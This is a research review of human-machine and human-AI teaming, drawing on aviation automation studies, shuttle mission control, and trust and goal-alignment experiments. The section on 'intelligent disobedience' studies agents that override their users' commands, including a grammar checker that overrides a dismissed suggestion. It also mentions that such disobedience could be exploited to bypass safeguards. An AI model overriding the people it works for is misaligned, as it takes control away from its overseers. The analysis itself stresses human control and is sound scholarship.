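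The National Academies committee discussed Shneiderman's argument in 2022 and noted that Groom and Nass had made similar points in 2007. It granted that the arguments had merit and that current AI fell well short of an effective teammate. In response, it defined a team by what its members do and need to know, whether they are people or machines. Spelling out those functions would give designers something to aim for, and the committee expected coordination to matter more as machines became more capable. It also denied that calling a machine a teammate gives it equal authority or responsibility. Both sides agree that people should be in charge, and the committee cites Shneiderman in support of human leadership. They still disagree, largely about how the word "teammate" affects designers and users.

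Researchers can measure the effects of calling AI a teammate, but they have only started to. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson suggests that the label could backfire if employees feel that their organisation is devaluing them. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025) describes knowledge workers who approach conversational AI as a tool but interact with it much as they would with a person. If so, changing the label may not change much. *What's in a Name?* (2026), an article in the journal *Human Factors*, begins by observing that use of the term "teammate" has outpaced the evidence about it. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays on the dispute, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), in its June 2026 issue.

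A functional definition describes what a team member does during the work, so it doesn't settle whether a machine can commit to anything. The Basic Compact also covers what a member will do when given a reason to stop, and months of good performance may never test that.

### Stating a commitment and having one

Some of the doubts from 2004 are less convincing now. The online directions service couldn't find the least confusing route, but a language model can ask which roads and landmarks the traveller knows. It can also state a goal, accept a correction and propose an alternative, which covers much of what Klein and colleagues meant by goal negotiation.

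Their worry about predictability has held up better. Language models adapt to their users far more than the software of 2004 did, and the more a system adapts, the harder it is to predict. When a machine talks like a colleague, people are also inclined to predict it as they would a colleague, by imagining themselves in its place, though it may work quite differently. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on decision support, describes a "fluency trap" that raises people's trust without improving their decisions. A fluently worded promise could similarly make people so confident in the Compact that they stop checking whether it still holds.

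If a language model wrote, "I'll tell you before I stop," Clancey would not count this as a commitment. He held that the goal descriptions in computer models do not function like a person's own conception of what they are doing, and the promise seems to be another such description. On his view, even a perfect record of keeping such promises would not be enough, because the machine would still lack a self. Levesque and colleagues' definition of commitment, which Tambe adapted for software pilots, depends only on what an agent believes and wants and does not mention consciousness.

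The second standard is more useful for coordination. Bob needs Alice to warn him before she turns off, and her inner life matters to him only as far as it affects whether she warns him.

By that standard a promise is still weak evidence. A machine can make a promise in a second, but the promise has to keep affecting what it does hours later, when its instructions have changed or a different task has come up. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, points out that AI agents need persistent memory to connect one call to the system with the next. People can't rely on an agent to keep a promise if it loses its record of the promise between calls. People who break promises also risk blame and a bad reputation, but it isn't obvious what a machine risks. A better test would be to give the machine a reason to drop out and see whether it tells anyone first.

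### Deferring and disobeying

The machine's commitment plays little part in recent design advice. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, derived fourteen rules of thumb from a review of 120 articles and revised them after trials with eight practitioners and then thirteen more. Most of the rules are about displays. For example, signals should stand out, and users should be able to see what mode the machine is in and predict what it will do next. The display should also reveal when the machine is "misaligned", which here means that its picture of the world is wrong, as when mud covers a car's sensors. Jalaeian and colleagues describe coordination as work toward a common goal, but none of their rules requires the machine to accept one, so a machine incapable of commitment could satisfy them all. They acknowledge that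 it is still an open question whether following the rules improves joint work.

Jalaeian and colleagues include "defer to people" among their rules, because people are responsible for the outcome and so must be able to take full control. They cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to regain control. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Mirsky, a computer scientist at Tufts University, argues that strict obedience limits what a machine can contribute. Her model is the guide dog, which learns to refuse a command to walk forward when a car is coming. She and Peter Stone divide this "intelligent disobedience" into five steps:

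1. The agent holds a standing goal, such as keeping its handler safe.
2. It works out what the handler wants at the moment.
3. It infers how the handler plans to get it.
4. It checks whether the plan fits both the standing goal and the immediate one.
5. If the plan doesn't fit, the agent proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the command.

A guide robot might find that the next turn is safe but leads toward a crossing its handler can't manage, and suggest another route. Making that suggestion is ordinary goal negotiation, and only overriding the handler conflicts with deferring to people. Mirsky does not consistently distinguish suggesting from overriding. She writes that the user of a support tool still decides whether to accept a correction, but one of her examples is a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion.

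The guide dog and the 737 Max's software both overrode a person in a way meant to keep people safe. The dog can see a car that its handler can't, but the software was acting on a faulty sensor reading, and the pilots could tell that something was wrong. Goals were not the problem in either case. Disobedience helps when the dog or machine has information the person lacks, and shared goals can't guarantee that.

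Mirsky recommends that research begin with cases in which the machine's objectives fully match those of its human teammates, and that designers keep ultimate control. The off-switch model, a formal account of when a machine has reason to let people shut it down, is relevant to that control. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) has since modeled disobedience as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. Mirsky also warns that people could exploit a machine's ability to disobey to make it bypass its own safeguards.

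Her condition about matching objectives is important because, in the fourth step, the agent judges a person's plan against its own standing goal. If the person would reject that goal, the same procedure leads the agent to override people when they are right.

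## Field and simulator studies of people and automation at work

Much of joint activity theory rests on observing skilled people, mainly flight crews, air traffic controllers and the teams that ran space shuttle missions. Researchers watched real work, or put professionals in a simulator and introduced a fault. In most of the cases they describe, everyone involved wanted the same outcome, but coordination still failed, usually because someone was wrong about what a partner knew or was doing.

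### How silence confirms a mistaken belief

The missing handouts for the Vienna talk are an example of what Klein and colleagues call the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. Party A assumes that party B knows something, B doesn't know to ask about it, and A takes B's silence as confirmation. A then interprets B's later remarks as if B had the information, and finds a way to explain anything odd that B does. The explanations get more elaborate until something happens that A can't explain, which Klein and colleagues call a coordination surprise. They remark that people usually then wonder whether their partner is stupid or crazy. Ordinary ignorance does less harm, since someone who knows that a colleague lacks a fact can supply it.

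One of their examples comes from a simulator study of how airline crews make decisions. The researchers gave a crew an otherwise routine flight with a fuel leak in one wing. Such leaks are rare, and the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that if fuel was escaping, that wing would be getting lighter and the aircraft would handle differently. He asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to confirm the leak.

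Afterwards the researchers showed the crew a videotape of the flight. When the captain and the flight engineer heard that "no", they thought they had found the culprit. The first officer asked to see the tape again. He said the aircraft had been handling badly, and keeping it level had taken so much of his attention that he lost track of the others' discussion. He assumed they already knew about the leak. Since he was managing to keep the aircraft level, he didn't think he was having trouble. He would presumably have said yes if the captain had asked whether the aircraft was out of balance.

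The tape alone shows only a pilot giving a wrong answer to a simple question. The debriefing adds his explanation, but this is weaker evidence than the recording because the tape had embarrassed him and he had already learned that the leak was real.

The flight from Dallas to Miami that ended up in thunderstorms followed the same pattern across two organisations, with the captain as party A and the second control centre as party B. The airline's dispatcher was responsible for about thirty other aircraft. Once the captain and the first control centre had agreed to the new route, the dispatcher considered the matter closed and turned to his other flights, so he wasn't there to explain the change when the second centre cancelled it. The second centre's controller was concentrating on north–south routes along Florida's east coast and had incomplete data about the weather that worried the captain.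 The common goal of a safe flight was too general for the controller to work out which route to approve without knowing why the dispatcher had changed it.

Even one case like these is enough to show that a common goal doesn't guarantee coordination. But the cases can't show how often coordination breaks down in this way among people with a common goal, because Klein and colleagues chose incidents in which something had gone wrong. Flights on which the captain mentions the storms and the controller restores the new route don't get written up. The cases also can't show how much a common goal helps, since they include no comparable crew whose members had different goals.

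Klein and colleagues list six reasons why teams lose common ground. For example, members may be new to each other or looking at different data. None of the six is a conflict over goals. The closest is that members may not realise a colleague has a heavier workload or competing priorities.

Klein and colleagues doubt that having people repeat back what they have understood would help much. The assistant who sent only the slides for Vienna would have described what she was sending only if she had been unsure about it, and in that case she would have asked. They think Klein could best have prevented the mistake by explaining what the request was for. An explanation would probably have helped the Miami flight too, since the second centre apparently had the new route but not the reason for it. In both cases, people would have supported a colleague's purpose if they had known what it was.

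### A runway change that deleted the altitude limits

Similar breakdowns occur between people and machines. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, studied pilots on full simulated flights in the Airbus A320, one of the most highly automated airliners of the time. In one scenario, described by Klein and colleagues, air traffic control clears the pilot to approach runway 24 Left and sets altitude limits for several points on the way down. The pilot enters them into the flight computer. An equipment failure then forces a switch to the parallel runway, 24 Right. When the pilot enters the new runway, the computer accepts it but deletes the altitude limits, which still apply. The only sign is that two indications disappear from the display.

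Two of the 18 experienced pilots caught the deletion in time to stop the aircraft from breaking a limit. Twelve noticed it too late, and four never noticed or never understood what had happened.

The episode closely fits the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. The pilot assumed that the computer still had the limits, but it no longer had them and could not detect that they were missing. No query appeared, so the pilot had no reason to suspect a problem. A human copilot would have kept applying the limits, because the runway change had nothing to do with them.

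It is less obvious whether the pilot and the machine had a common goal here. The people who designed, bought and flew the aircraft presumably all wanted a safe descent within the limits. But the computer was now following a target that left out the limits, while the pilot still meant to respect them. Goal alignment had broken down because common ground had, without any change in anyone's values. A pilot can therefore begin a descent with the machine set to the right goal and end with it set to a different one, without ever deciding to change it. This evidence suggests that goal alignment has to be maintained during a task, much as common ground does.

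The scenario put every pilot in a situation where the design was likely to mislead them, so the result of 16 failures out of 18 doesn't show how often this happens in airline service. The result also doesn't separate the effect of deleting the limits from the effect of signalling the deletion so faintly.

The problem persisted with more advanced automation. A320 pilots still made mode errors, meaning they gave the automation an instruction suited to a different setting from the one it was in. Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots seemed to have more opportunities than before to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the automated systems did more on their own and were more closely linked. Woods (2025) has since extended the concern to AI agents.

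### Why crews notice late

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, combined their simulator studies, pilot surveys, incident reports and accident investigations. They found that automation was most likely to surprise a crew when it acted without being instructed to immediately beforehand, the pilots had gaps in their understanding of how it worked, and the displays gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next.

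Crews generally discovered the misunderstanding from the aircraft's unexpected behaviour, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then there may be little time to correct the problem, which probably explains why so many of the pilots who noticed the missing altitude limits could not recover.

Woods and Sarter describe the evidence as a funnel. Researchers who watch crews in a simulator see many coordination problems. The same problems occur occasionally in airline service, mostly without harm, and in a few cases they contribute to an accident or a near miss. Pilots' skill explains much of this decrease. Crews and training departments develop workarounds for clumsy systems, and *How to make automated systems team players* credits people's resourcefulness with making many such systems perform adequately. A good safety record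 is therefore poor evidence that people and automation are coordinating well.

In 1994, an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after the crew and the autopilot took conflicting actions. According to the aviation journalist Learmount, the pilots did not trim the nose down by hand, and an automatic anti-stall system then increased engine power. The extra thrust pushed the nose up further, until it reached 52 degrees. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground tail first, just short of the runway. A human factors team listed confusion about autopilot modes and poor knowledge of the automation among the causes, and said that the same factors were frequent in other accidents and incidents. The anti-stall system helped cause the stall it was designed to prevent, which the crew also wanted to avoid.

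Accident investigators know the outcome, and *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) discusses how that knowledge affects people's judgements about error. Once a reviewer knows which indication mattered, it is hard to imagine how the crew missed it. The choice of cases can also partly determine the findings. In late 2005 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in the United States set up a data review restricted to mode confusion and mode awareness. Such a review can trace how mode confusion develops, but it cannot compare it with other causes of trouble.

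### Automation that compensates silently

In the example from *Ten Challenges*, automation hides the effect of ice on a wing, and the misunderstanding builds up more slowly. One wing gradually loses lift, but the automation compensates, so the aircraft keeps to its path and the crew sees a normal flight. Woods and Sarter call the late handover a "bumpy transfer of control" because the crew has to fly an aircraft that has become hard to control while finding out why. Engine trouble can also lead to this kind of handover. The better the automation compensates, the longer the crew stays unaware of the fault and the worse the fault is when they learn of it.

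In a well-coordinated human crew, a pilot who had to work harder and harder to hold the aircraft on course would say so, or the captain would notice and ask. The autopilot serves the same purpose and may do the job just as well for a while, but it gives the crew no sign that holding the course is getting harder.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed inappropriate feedback for difficulties like this one and denied that aircraft had too much automation. He concluded that designers should make automation either less or more intelligent. A simpler autopilot would presumably have left the crew to feel the trouble for themselves, and a more sophisticated one could have alerted them to it.

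It is difficult to tell practitioners what the automation is doing at the right moment. Designers have tried sounding a warning whenever the automation is active, but practitioners usually remove it as a nuisance. Woods and Sarter wanted feedback that builds up gradually as the system comes under strain. Sarter and her colleagues developed signals that pilots feel on the skin, and Klein and colleagues report some success with them. The signals let pilots stay aware of what the automation is doing while they attend to something else, and look into only the changes that seem unusual.

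Even with better feedback, the crew has a poor choice if the system works only in fully automatic or fully manual mode. They can leave the whole problem to the machine, or take over completely as the situation worsens and lose the machine's help. Woods and Sarter argue that users need to be able to redirect the machine and keep working with it. This need grows as a situation becomes more unusual or dangerous, because people then have more to monitor and more to tell each other, and a clumsy machine tends to require extra effort at the same time.

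### Listening in at mission control

Controllers in space shuttle mission control also had to keep track of what others were doing to connected systems, and they had a better way to do it. About sixteen of them sat in the front room in Houston, each responsible for an area such as electrical power, with support from specialists in back rooms. They talked over audio channels called voice loops. Each controller could listen to any loop but speak on only some. Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, in *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, observed controllers for more than 130 hours, during parts of four missions and 27 simulations.

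Controllers typically listened to at least four loops at once. Before calling a colleague who looked after another subsystem, a controller listened to the loop between that colleague and her back room to judge how busy she was and whether the call could wait. He then gave her name followed by his own, and she answered "Go ahead" or "Standby". In a crisis anyone could override other traffic by calling "Break! Break!", though controllers rarely did.

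During the ascent of shuttle mission STS-76, a back-room specialist noticed that the shuttle was losing hydraulic fluid. He and the front-room controller for mechanical systems each estimated the rate, compared results, and settled on roughly 0.3 to 0.6 percent a minute, below the 1 percent at which the shuttle would have had to abort its ascent. The controller then briefly summarized the problem for the flight director, who was in charge of the mission. The controller for the booster engines, who had a routine update to give, waited for a pause in their exchange.

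Many of the other controllers immediately began listening to the mechanical team's back-room loop. The mechanical systems controller at first recommended cutting the mission from seven days to three. Every controller soon had to estimate how that would affect their own subsystem, and those who had been listening had already had time to think about the effects.

On an open loop, a mistake is less likely to be met with silence and taken as correct. A controller who overhears a misunderstanding can correct it, even if neither speaker would have thought to consult her. A shared display may not offer this protection. Klein and colleagues describe a military exercise in which a large screen showed an important event to a whole command post. The brigade commander couldn't tell from the screen whether one of his staff had noticed, so he radioed the man to point it out.

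Listening in helps only the people on duty. Patterson and Woods observed sixteen shift changes during the STS-76 mission and found that a missing update could leave the incoming controller unprepared (*Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*).

Patterson and colleagues wanted to explain why the voice loops worked, so they studied a success, whereas most researchers in this area study failures. They did not compare it with a control room that lacked the loops. The controllers had also rehearsed together in realistic simulations and followed strict rules about who could speak where. Patterson and colleagues make a good case for how listening in helps, but they did not measure how much it helps.

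### Parties with different priorities

Mission control also offers some evidence about people whose priorities differ. Everyone there wanted the astronauts home safely, but each controller looked after one part of the shuttle, and the flight director had to weigh the aims of the mission against the risks to different subsystems. The hydraulic leak forced such a choice, because cutting the mission to three days would have lost more than half the planned time in orbit. The controllers worked out the consequences for their own subsystems, and the flight director decided. This could work without the controllers agreeing with one another, as long as they accepted the flight director's authority, but separate organisations often have nobody with that authority.

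Airlines and air traffic control are closer to that situation. A dispatcher works for the airline and looks after its flights, while a controller manages all the traffic in a region. They reconcile their plans through approvals, so both the captain and the controllers must agree to a new route. On the Miami flight, people gave and withdrew approvals without telling each other their reasons.

They can also interfere with each other over smaller matters. Klein and colleagues cite research on accidents that interruptions contributed to. In some, air traffic controllers asked pilots for information during a checklist, and the pilots then left out critical steps. The controller's need for an answer briefly conflicted with the crew's need to finish the checklist. Unlike a flight controller in Houston, the air traffic controller could not listen in first to check whether the crew was busy.

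Woods and Sarter describe a slower conflict among the organisations that make, buy and use cockpit automation. They all have reason to want safe aircraft, but manufacturers also compete for customers and airlines want to spend less on training. The cockpit became complicated without anyone planning it, as manufacturers added modes to suit different customers. Modes with the same purpose had different names on different aircraft. Each airline taught its own selection of "basic" modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service. When training improved, airlines tended to shorten the courses and keep the standard the same.

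When coordination between crews and automation broke down, some designers replied that the system had "performed as designed", or that they had only supplied what the customer asked for. Airlines coped by restricting which features pilots could use. One remark from the training side was that the most important thing to learn is when to switch the automation off. Woods and Sarter paraphrased these comments from conversations across the industry, so they illustrate the pressures but don't measure them. If the account is right, the organisations had enough in common to keep aircraft flying, but pilots had to make up for much of what the organisations had failed to settle among themselves.

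There is little other evidence on differing goals. Klein and colleagues don't describe a case to support their remark about peacekeeping missions. Their examples also don't include disaster response, which would be a good place to look because agencies with separate responsibilities have to share roads and information at short notice.

In all of these cases, the parties had different priorities, but they also differed in other ways, such as what they knew and whom they could talk to. The controller who cancelled the Miami reroute had different concerns from the dispatcher and also lacked the dispatcher's information about the storms. Either difference could explain the decision. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to give both parties the same information and vary only what they wanted.

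## Experiments that vary how far a machine's goals match a person's

Experiments at the University of Michigan have come close to isolating the effect of a difference in goals. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), presented at a conference in March 2024, describes two that they carried out with Joseph Lyons and Jessie Yang. In both, a robot advised people who had to trade safety against speed, and the researchers varied whether the robot weighed the two as the person did. They called this "value alignment", but it is goal alignment because it concerns priorities within a single task.

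### The search mission

Fifty-four students each played a soldier searching a simulated town for gunmen. Each mission covered 40 sites. Before the soldier entered a site, a drone scanned it and reported the chance of a threat inside. The robot then advised the participant either to send in an armoured vehicle first or to go straight in, and the participant decided. The vehicle took about 15 seconds to deploy. Going in without it saved that time, but the soldier lost five points of health if a gunman was inside. According to *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), 23 of the 40 sites in the second experiment held a threat and participants had 25 minutes. Sending the vehicle to every site would have taken about ten of those minutes.

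Participants knew that they should protect the soldier's health and finish quickly, but nobody told them how to balance the two. Before each mission they set a slider to show which mattered more to them, and after each site they rated their trust in the robot's advice. Everyone completed three missions, one with each of these robots, in an order that varied between participants:

- The non-learner assumes that the person's priorities match its own.
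- The non-adaptive learner estimates the person's priorities from their choices. It uses the estimate to predict how the person will act and how far they will trust it, but it still bases its advice on its own priorities.
- The adaptive learner estimates the person's priorities in the same way and then adopts them.

Both learners use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. They keep a probability for every weighting of health against time, and after each choice a participant makes, they raise the probability of the weightings that would have made that choice likely. If the participant sends in the vehicle against the robot's advice, weightings that favour health become more probable. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal model of a machine that helps a person while learning what the person wants, uses a similar idea.

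The non-adaptive learner makes the experiment more informative because both learners have an estimate of the person's goal, but only the adaptive learner shares that goal.

### How different priorities turn into different advice

The robot and the person each score an outcome with a reward function. Let *w* be the weight on health, between 0 and 1, so that the weight on time is 1 − *w*. The loss at a site is then

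*w* × (cost of injury) + (1 − *w*) × (cost of delay).

In the simulation that Bhat and colleagues ran alongside the experiments, an injury and a delay each cost 10. Suppose the chance of a threat is *p*. Going in unprotected has an expected loss of 10*wp*, and sending the vehicle costs 10(1 − *w*) for certain. Protection is therefore worth the delay when

*p* > (1 − *w*) / *w*.

A person who gives health a weight of 0.7 wants to send the vehicle whenever the threat exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A robot that gives health a weight of 0.6 recommends sending it only above 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. They disagree only when the threat is between those two values. At a threat of 0.2 both favor going straight in, and at 0.9 both favor sending the vehicle.

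How often that happens depends on the sites. The drone's readings in the simulation clustered around 0.1 where there was no gunman and around 0.9 where there was one, so this pair would seldom disagree. The person could finish a mission without discovering that the robot gave less weight to the soldier's health. But if the robot's weight on health drops by another 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.5, its threshold rises to 1 and it never recommends the vehicle, so it would disagree with the person at nearly every dangerous site.

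This calculation leaves out changes in trust, which the robots' planning included. Bad advice would lower the person's trust and make them less likely to follow later advice, which can move the thresholds.

### Results with and without a good first estimate

The learning robots need a starting estimate of what people want. In Experiment 1, with 30 participants, this estimate came from earlier students who had done the same task and mostly cared more about health than time. In Experiment 2, with 24 participants, the robots started with every weighting of health against time equally likely. The table gives the average for each robot. Trust runs from 0 to 1 and intended reliance from 1 to 7.

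| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: good starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intended reliance | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Experiment 2: no good starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
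| Advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intended reliance | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

In Experiment 1, adopting the person's priorities brought no measurable gain. The only significant difference favored the non-learner, which participants said they would rely on more than the adaptive learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it harder to predict. That would fit joint activity theory, which treats interpredictability as important, but they did not measure how predictable the robots were. They also compared the robots on seven measures, so the one significant difference may be due to chance.

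In Experiment 2, by contrast, participants trusted the adaptive learner much more, followed its advice at about seven more sites per mission and found the work less frustrating. They also thought they had performed better with it. Their measured performance was higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The non-adaptive learner estimated what the participant wanted but did hardly better than the non-learner. People evidently cared about the advice, and the estimate helped them little because it barely changed that advice. This isn't a fair test of whether knowing a partner's goals helps in joint work generally, because the robot couldn't use the knowledge as a colleague would. It couldn't say that the participant would probably want the vehicle here, or explain that it was recommending otherwise to save time.

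The starting estimate may have mattered in a second way. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, an early report on twelve engineering students, that the uniform starting distribution also set the weights of the two robots that did not adapt. Its average is 0.5, which weights health and time equally. If Experiment 2 followed the same practice, its fixed robots were a poor match for most students. The fixed robots in Experiment 1 would have had roughly the average student's priorities, which left the adaptive robot little to correct. Both results would then be consistent with the idea that adopting a person's priorities helps when the robot would otherwise have matched them poorly.

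A comparison between the experiments suggests the same thing. Average trust in the non-learner was 0.73 in Experiment 1 and 0.42 in Experiment 2, while trust in the adaptive learner fell only from 0.72 to 0.65. However, the experiments used different participants, who were not randomly assigned to one or the other.

These publications are not all independent of one another. The 2024 paper with the simulation reports the same 24 participants as Experiment 2. The report on twelve students found the same pattern, but the researchers published it while still collecting data, so those students may be among the 24.

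### Why the same mismatch costs more trust at high risk

The simulation paired an artificial person with an artificial robot and varied their weights and the danger. The person judges each piece of advice by its result, using their own weights. Trust tends to rise if the result was at least as good as the other option would have given, and to fall if it was worse. The person follows the next piece of advice with a probability equal to their trust. Otherwise, they choose for themselves, favouring the option with the better expected result.

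Bhat and colleagues found that a mismatch did little harm to trust when the chance of a threat at each site was 0.3, but could do a lot of harm when it was 0.7. The earlier formula shows why. Suppose a person weights health at 0.7 and the robot weights it at 0.5, so the robot always recommends going straight in. The person regrets that advice only when there turns out to be a gunman, which happens at about three sites in ten on the safer mission and seven in ten on the more dangerous one. The person therefore has fewer chances to notice the same mismatch on the safer mission.

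Perfectly matched priorities did not always produce trust either. In the simulation, trust was generally very low when both parties were extremely cautious. Suppose both weight health at 0.9, so that both want the vehicle whenever the threat exceeds about 0.11. At a site with a threat of 0.2, the robot recommends the vehicle, as the person would have chosen. But four times out of five the site is empty, and the simulated person then counts the delay as wasted and the advice as a failure. Bhat and colleagues concluded that a robot should perhaps not fully adopt the priorities of an extremely risk-averse person, since this could reduce both performance and trust.

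These results depend on the rule that makes the artificial person lose trust, so they show what would happen if people judged advice that way. The experiment with students partly supports them, because more than half of its sites were dangerous and the students lost trust in robots that did not adapt. The team did not repeat it with a less dangerous mission, and nobody has yet tested with people whether a mismatch matters less when the risk is low.

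### Higher trust without clearly better results

Team performance in the search mission was the percentage of health left at the end, multiplied by the participant's stated weight on health, plus the percentage of time left, multiplied by their weight on time. Someone who weighted health at 0.7 and time at 0.3, and finished with 60 percent of the soldier's health and 20 percent of the time, would score 48. Each team's score therefore depended on what its own human member wanted, and it should be higher if the machine's adopting those preferences improved the team's decisions.

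Bhat and colleagues offer a convincing reason why it didn't. The participants could see the drone's reading and how long the vehicle would take, which was usually enough to decide without the robot. They made much the same choices whichever robot they had. The adaptive learner came to recommend what they were going to do anyway, which made the work more pleasant. The task had little of the interdependence that Klein and colleagues consider essential to joint activity, so it is weak evidence about performance in work where a person can't manage alone.

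The sample was also too small to rule out a real improvement. The adaptive learner's teams averaged almost six points more than the non-learner's in Experiment 2, but individual scores varied widely. Bhat and Shi overstate the result when they write that alignment maintained "the same objective team performance", since a difference that fails a significance test may still exist. The University of Michigan's press release *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024) wrongly reports that the study demonstrated improved team performance. The significant improvement was in how well participants thought they had done.

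Another experiment, published in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), did find a loss of performance. A robot worked with people who were either risk-seeking or risk-averse, and its model of their attitude to risk was either right or wrong. A wrong model significantly reduced the team's reward and the number of tasks it completed, both in simulations and with people. It also reduced trust in the simulations. The robot's error was a false belief about its partner, so the study concerns common ground as much as goals. Still, it shows that the lack of a significant difference in the search mission is not a general rule.

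Advice that matches a person's own judgement can even hinder good results. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes a trade-off between earning people's trust and improving their decisions. People trust an AI system more when it agrees with them, particularly where they feel confident, but it improves their decisions only where it knows better and they follow its advice. The paper concludes that no single model can be best at both across all decisions. "Alignment" there means agreement with someone's judgement rather than with their goals, and the two are easy to confuse in the search mission. A robot with the student's priorities and better information about a site should sometimes contradict the student. Counting how often people followed the advice doesn't distinguish such a robot from one that simply agrees with them.

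Trust can be high even when a team performs poorly. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust and the worst performance. The most productive scenario, in which trust was recovering after earlier failures, had the lowest trust. The simulation involved no people, but it is a good reason not to read the rise from 0.42 to 0.65 as a sign that the teams worked better.

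### Delegating to a partner with other goals

In a master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, Lee (2024) studied how willing people were to hand over a decision to a partner whose goals either matched theirs or did not. The 132 participants imagined that they were doctors who could treat 13 of 20 patients. Each patient was worth points for profit, relationship with the clinic and severity of condition. Participants had to maximize their total points while meeting a target for the difference between the types of points. After making their selection, they learned about a human or automated partner who had chosen from the same 20 patients, and could keep their own list or use the partner's.

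No participant delegated to a partner whose goals differed from their own. When the partner's goals were similar to theirs, participants delegated more often to humans than to automation.

This effect is much stronger than any in the search mission, but the choice was easier. The participants had already finished their own lists, so they lost nothing by turning the partner down. They also learned how many points the partner's selection had earned. A list drawn up for a different purpose would probably look worse to them even if they didn't think about the partner's motives. Lee also had difficulty getting complete agreement on goals, even though she had told the participants which goals to adopt.

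People don't always tell a chatbot their full goal. Attig, Winzer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding successful human–AI teaming*, interpret joint activity theory as implying that a chatbot should serve the user's underlying aim and not only the literal request. They asked 182 people to work with four versions of a chatbot to find and correct errors in short encyclopedia articles. The versions differed in how well they served the user's goal and how much they did on their own initiative, and one did not carry out the requests at all. Participants rated the version that went beyond the literal request to do what the user wanted above one that stuck rigidly to the request and above those that failed to meet the user's goal.

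Attig and colleagues measured impressions such as warmth, competence and trustworthiness, but did not report whether the articles ended up with fewer errors. Their best-liked chatbot also did more of the work than the literal one, in addition to understanding the goal better. Users might have preferred it because it was more useful, without considering its goal.

People can also form an impression of a machine's values from a few sentences. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) had 17 participants choose keywords for pictures alongside two robot heads. The robots differed only in how they described some other pictures. For a picture of a parent and child, one said it was wonderful to have someone taking care of you, while the other said it liked the pastel colours. Participants recognised the first robot as more aware of human values, looked at it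 more and considered it more loyal, but their choices showed no clear preference for its advice. The study was very small, but because the robots followed a script, the difference in perceived loyalty came only from their descriptions.

### A common score and an inconsiderate partner

In the search mission, the researchers varied the robot's priorities. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, instead gave people and AI agents the same stated goal, a high team score, and varied how considerately the agent pursued it. Their 287 online participants played a game in which a person and an agent each steer a square around a circular area to catch moving targets. The targets are worth up to 15 points and vanish once caught, so two players who chase the same one waste effort. There were either 5 or 15 targets at a time. Each participant played with two of five agents and then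 said which they preferred. The table shows how often people chose each agent over the other one they had tried.

| Agent | How it plays | Preferred with 5 targets | Preferred with 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans the best route for itself, with no information about what the person is chasing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone any target the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
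| Divide | As Omit, and keeps to the half of the area where the person isn't | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | As Omit, and pauses before choosing each new target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | As Omit, and goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

People clearly disliked the Ignorant agent, although its teams scored well. With 5 targets they scored highest, closely followed by Omit's teams. With 15 targets, Omit's teams scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. The Ignorant agent caught more targets than any other agent, but its human partner caught fewer than usual, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Some participants complained that they had been competing with it.

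Mayer and colleagues then examined what predicted people's choices. Neither the person's own score nor the agent's had a noticeable effect. People preferred agents whose score was close to theirs, and minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also disliked agents that took targets they were already chasing. A statistical model based on these events in the game predicted 62 percent of choices. One based on participants' ratings of, for example, whether they and the agent had been a team predicted more than 80 percent.

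So a common goal was not enough to make people feel they had a partner. The Omit agent only had to identify which target the person was heading for and stay out of the way, and this made it far more popular with little or no loss in score. In joint activity theory's terms, both agents worked toward the same outcome, but only Omit adjusted its actions to its partner's.

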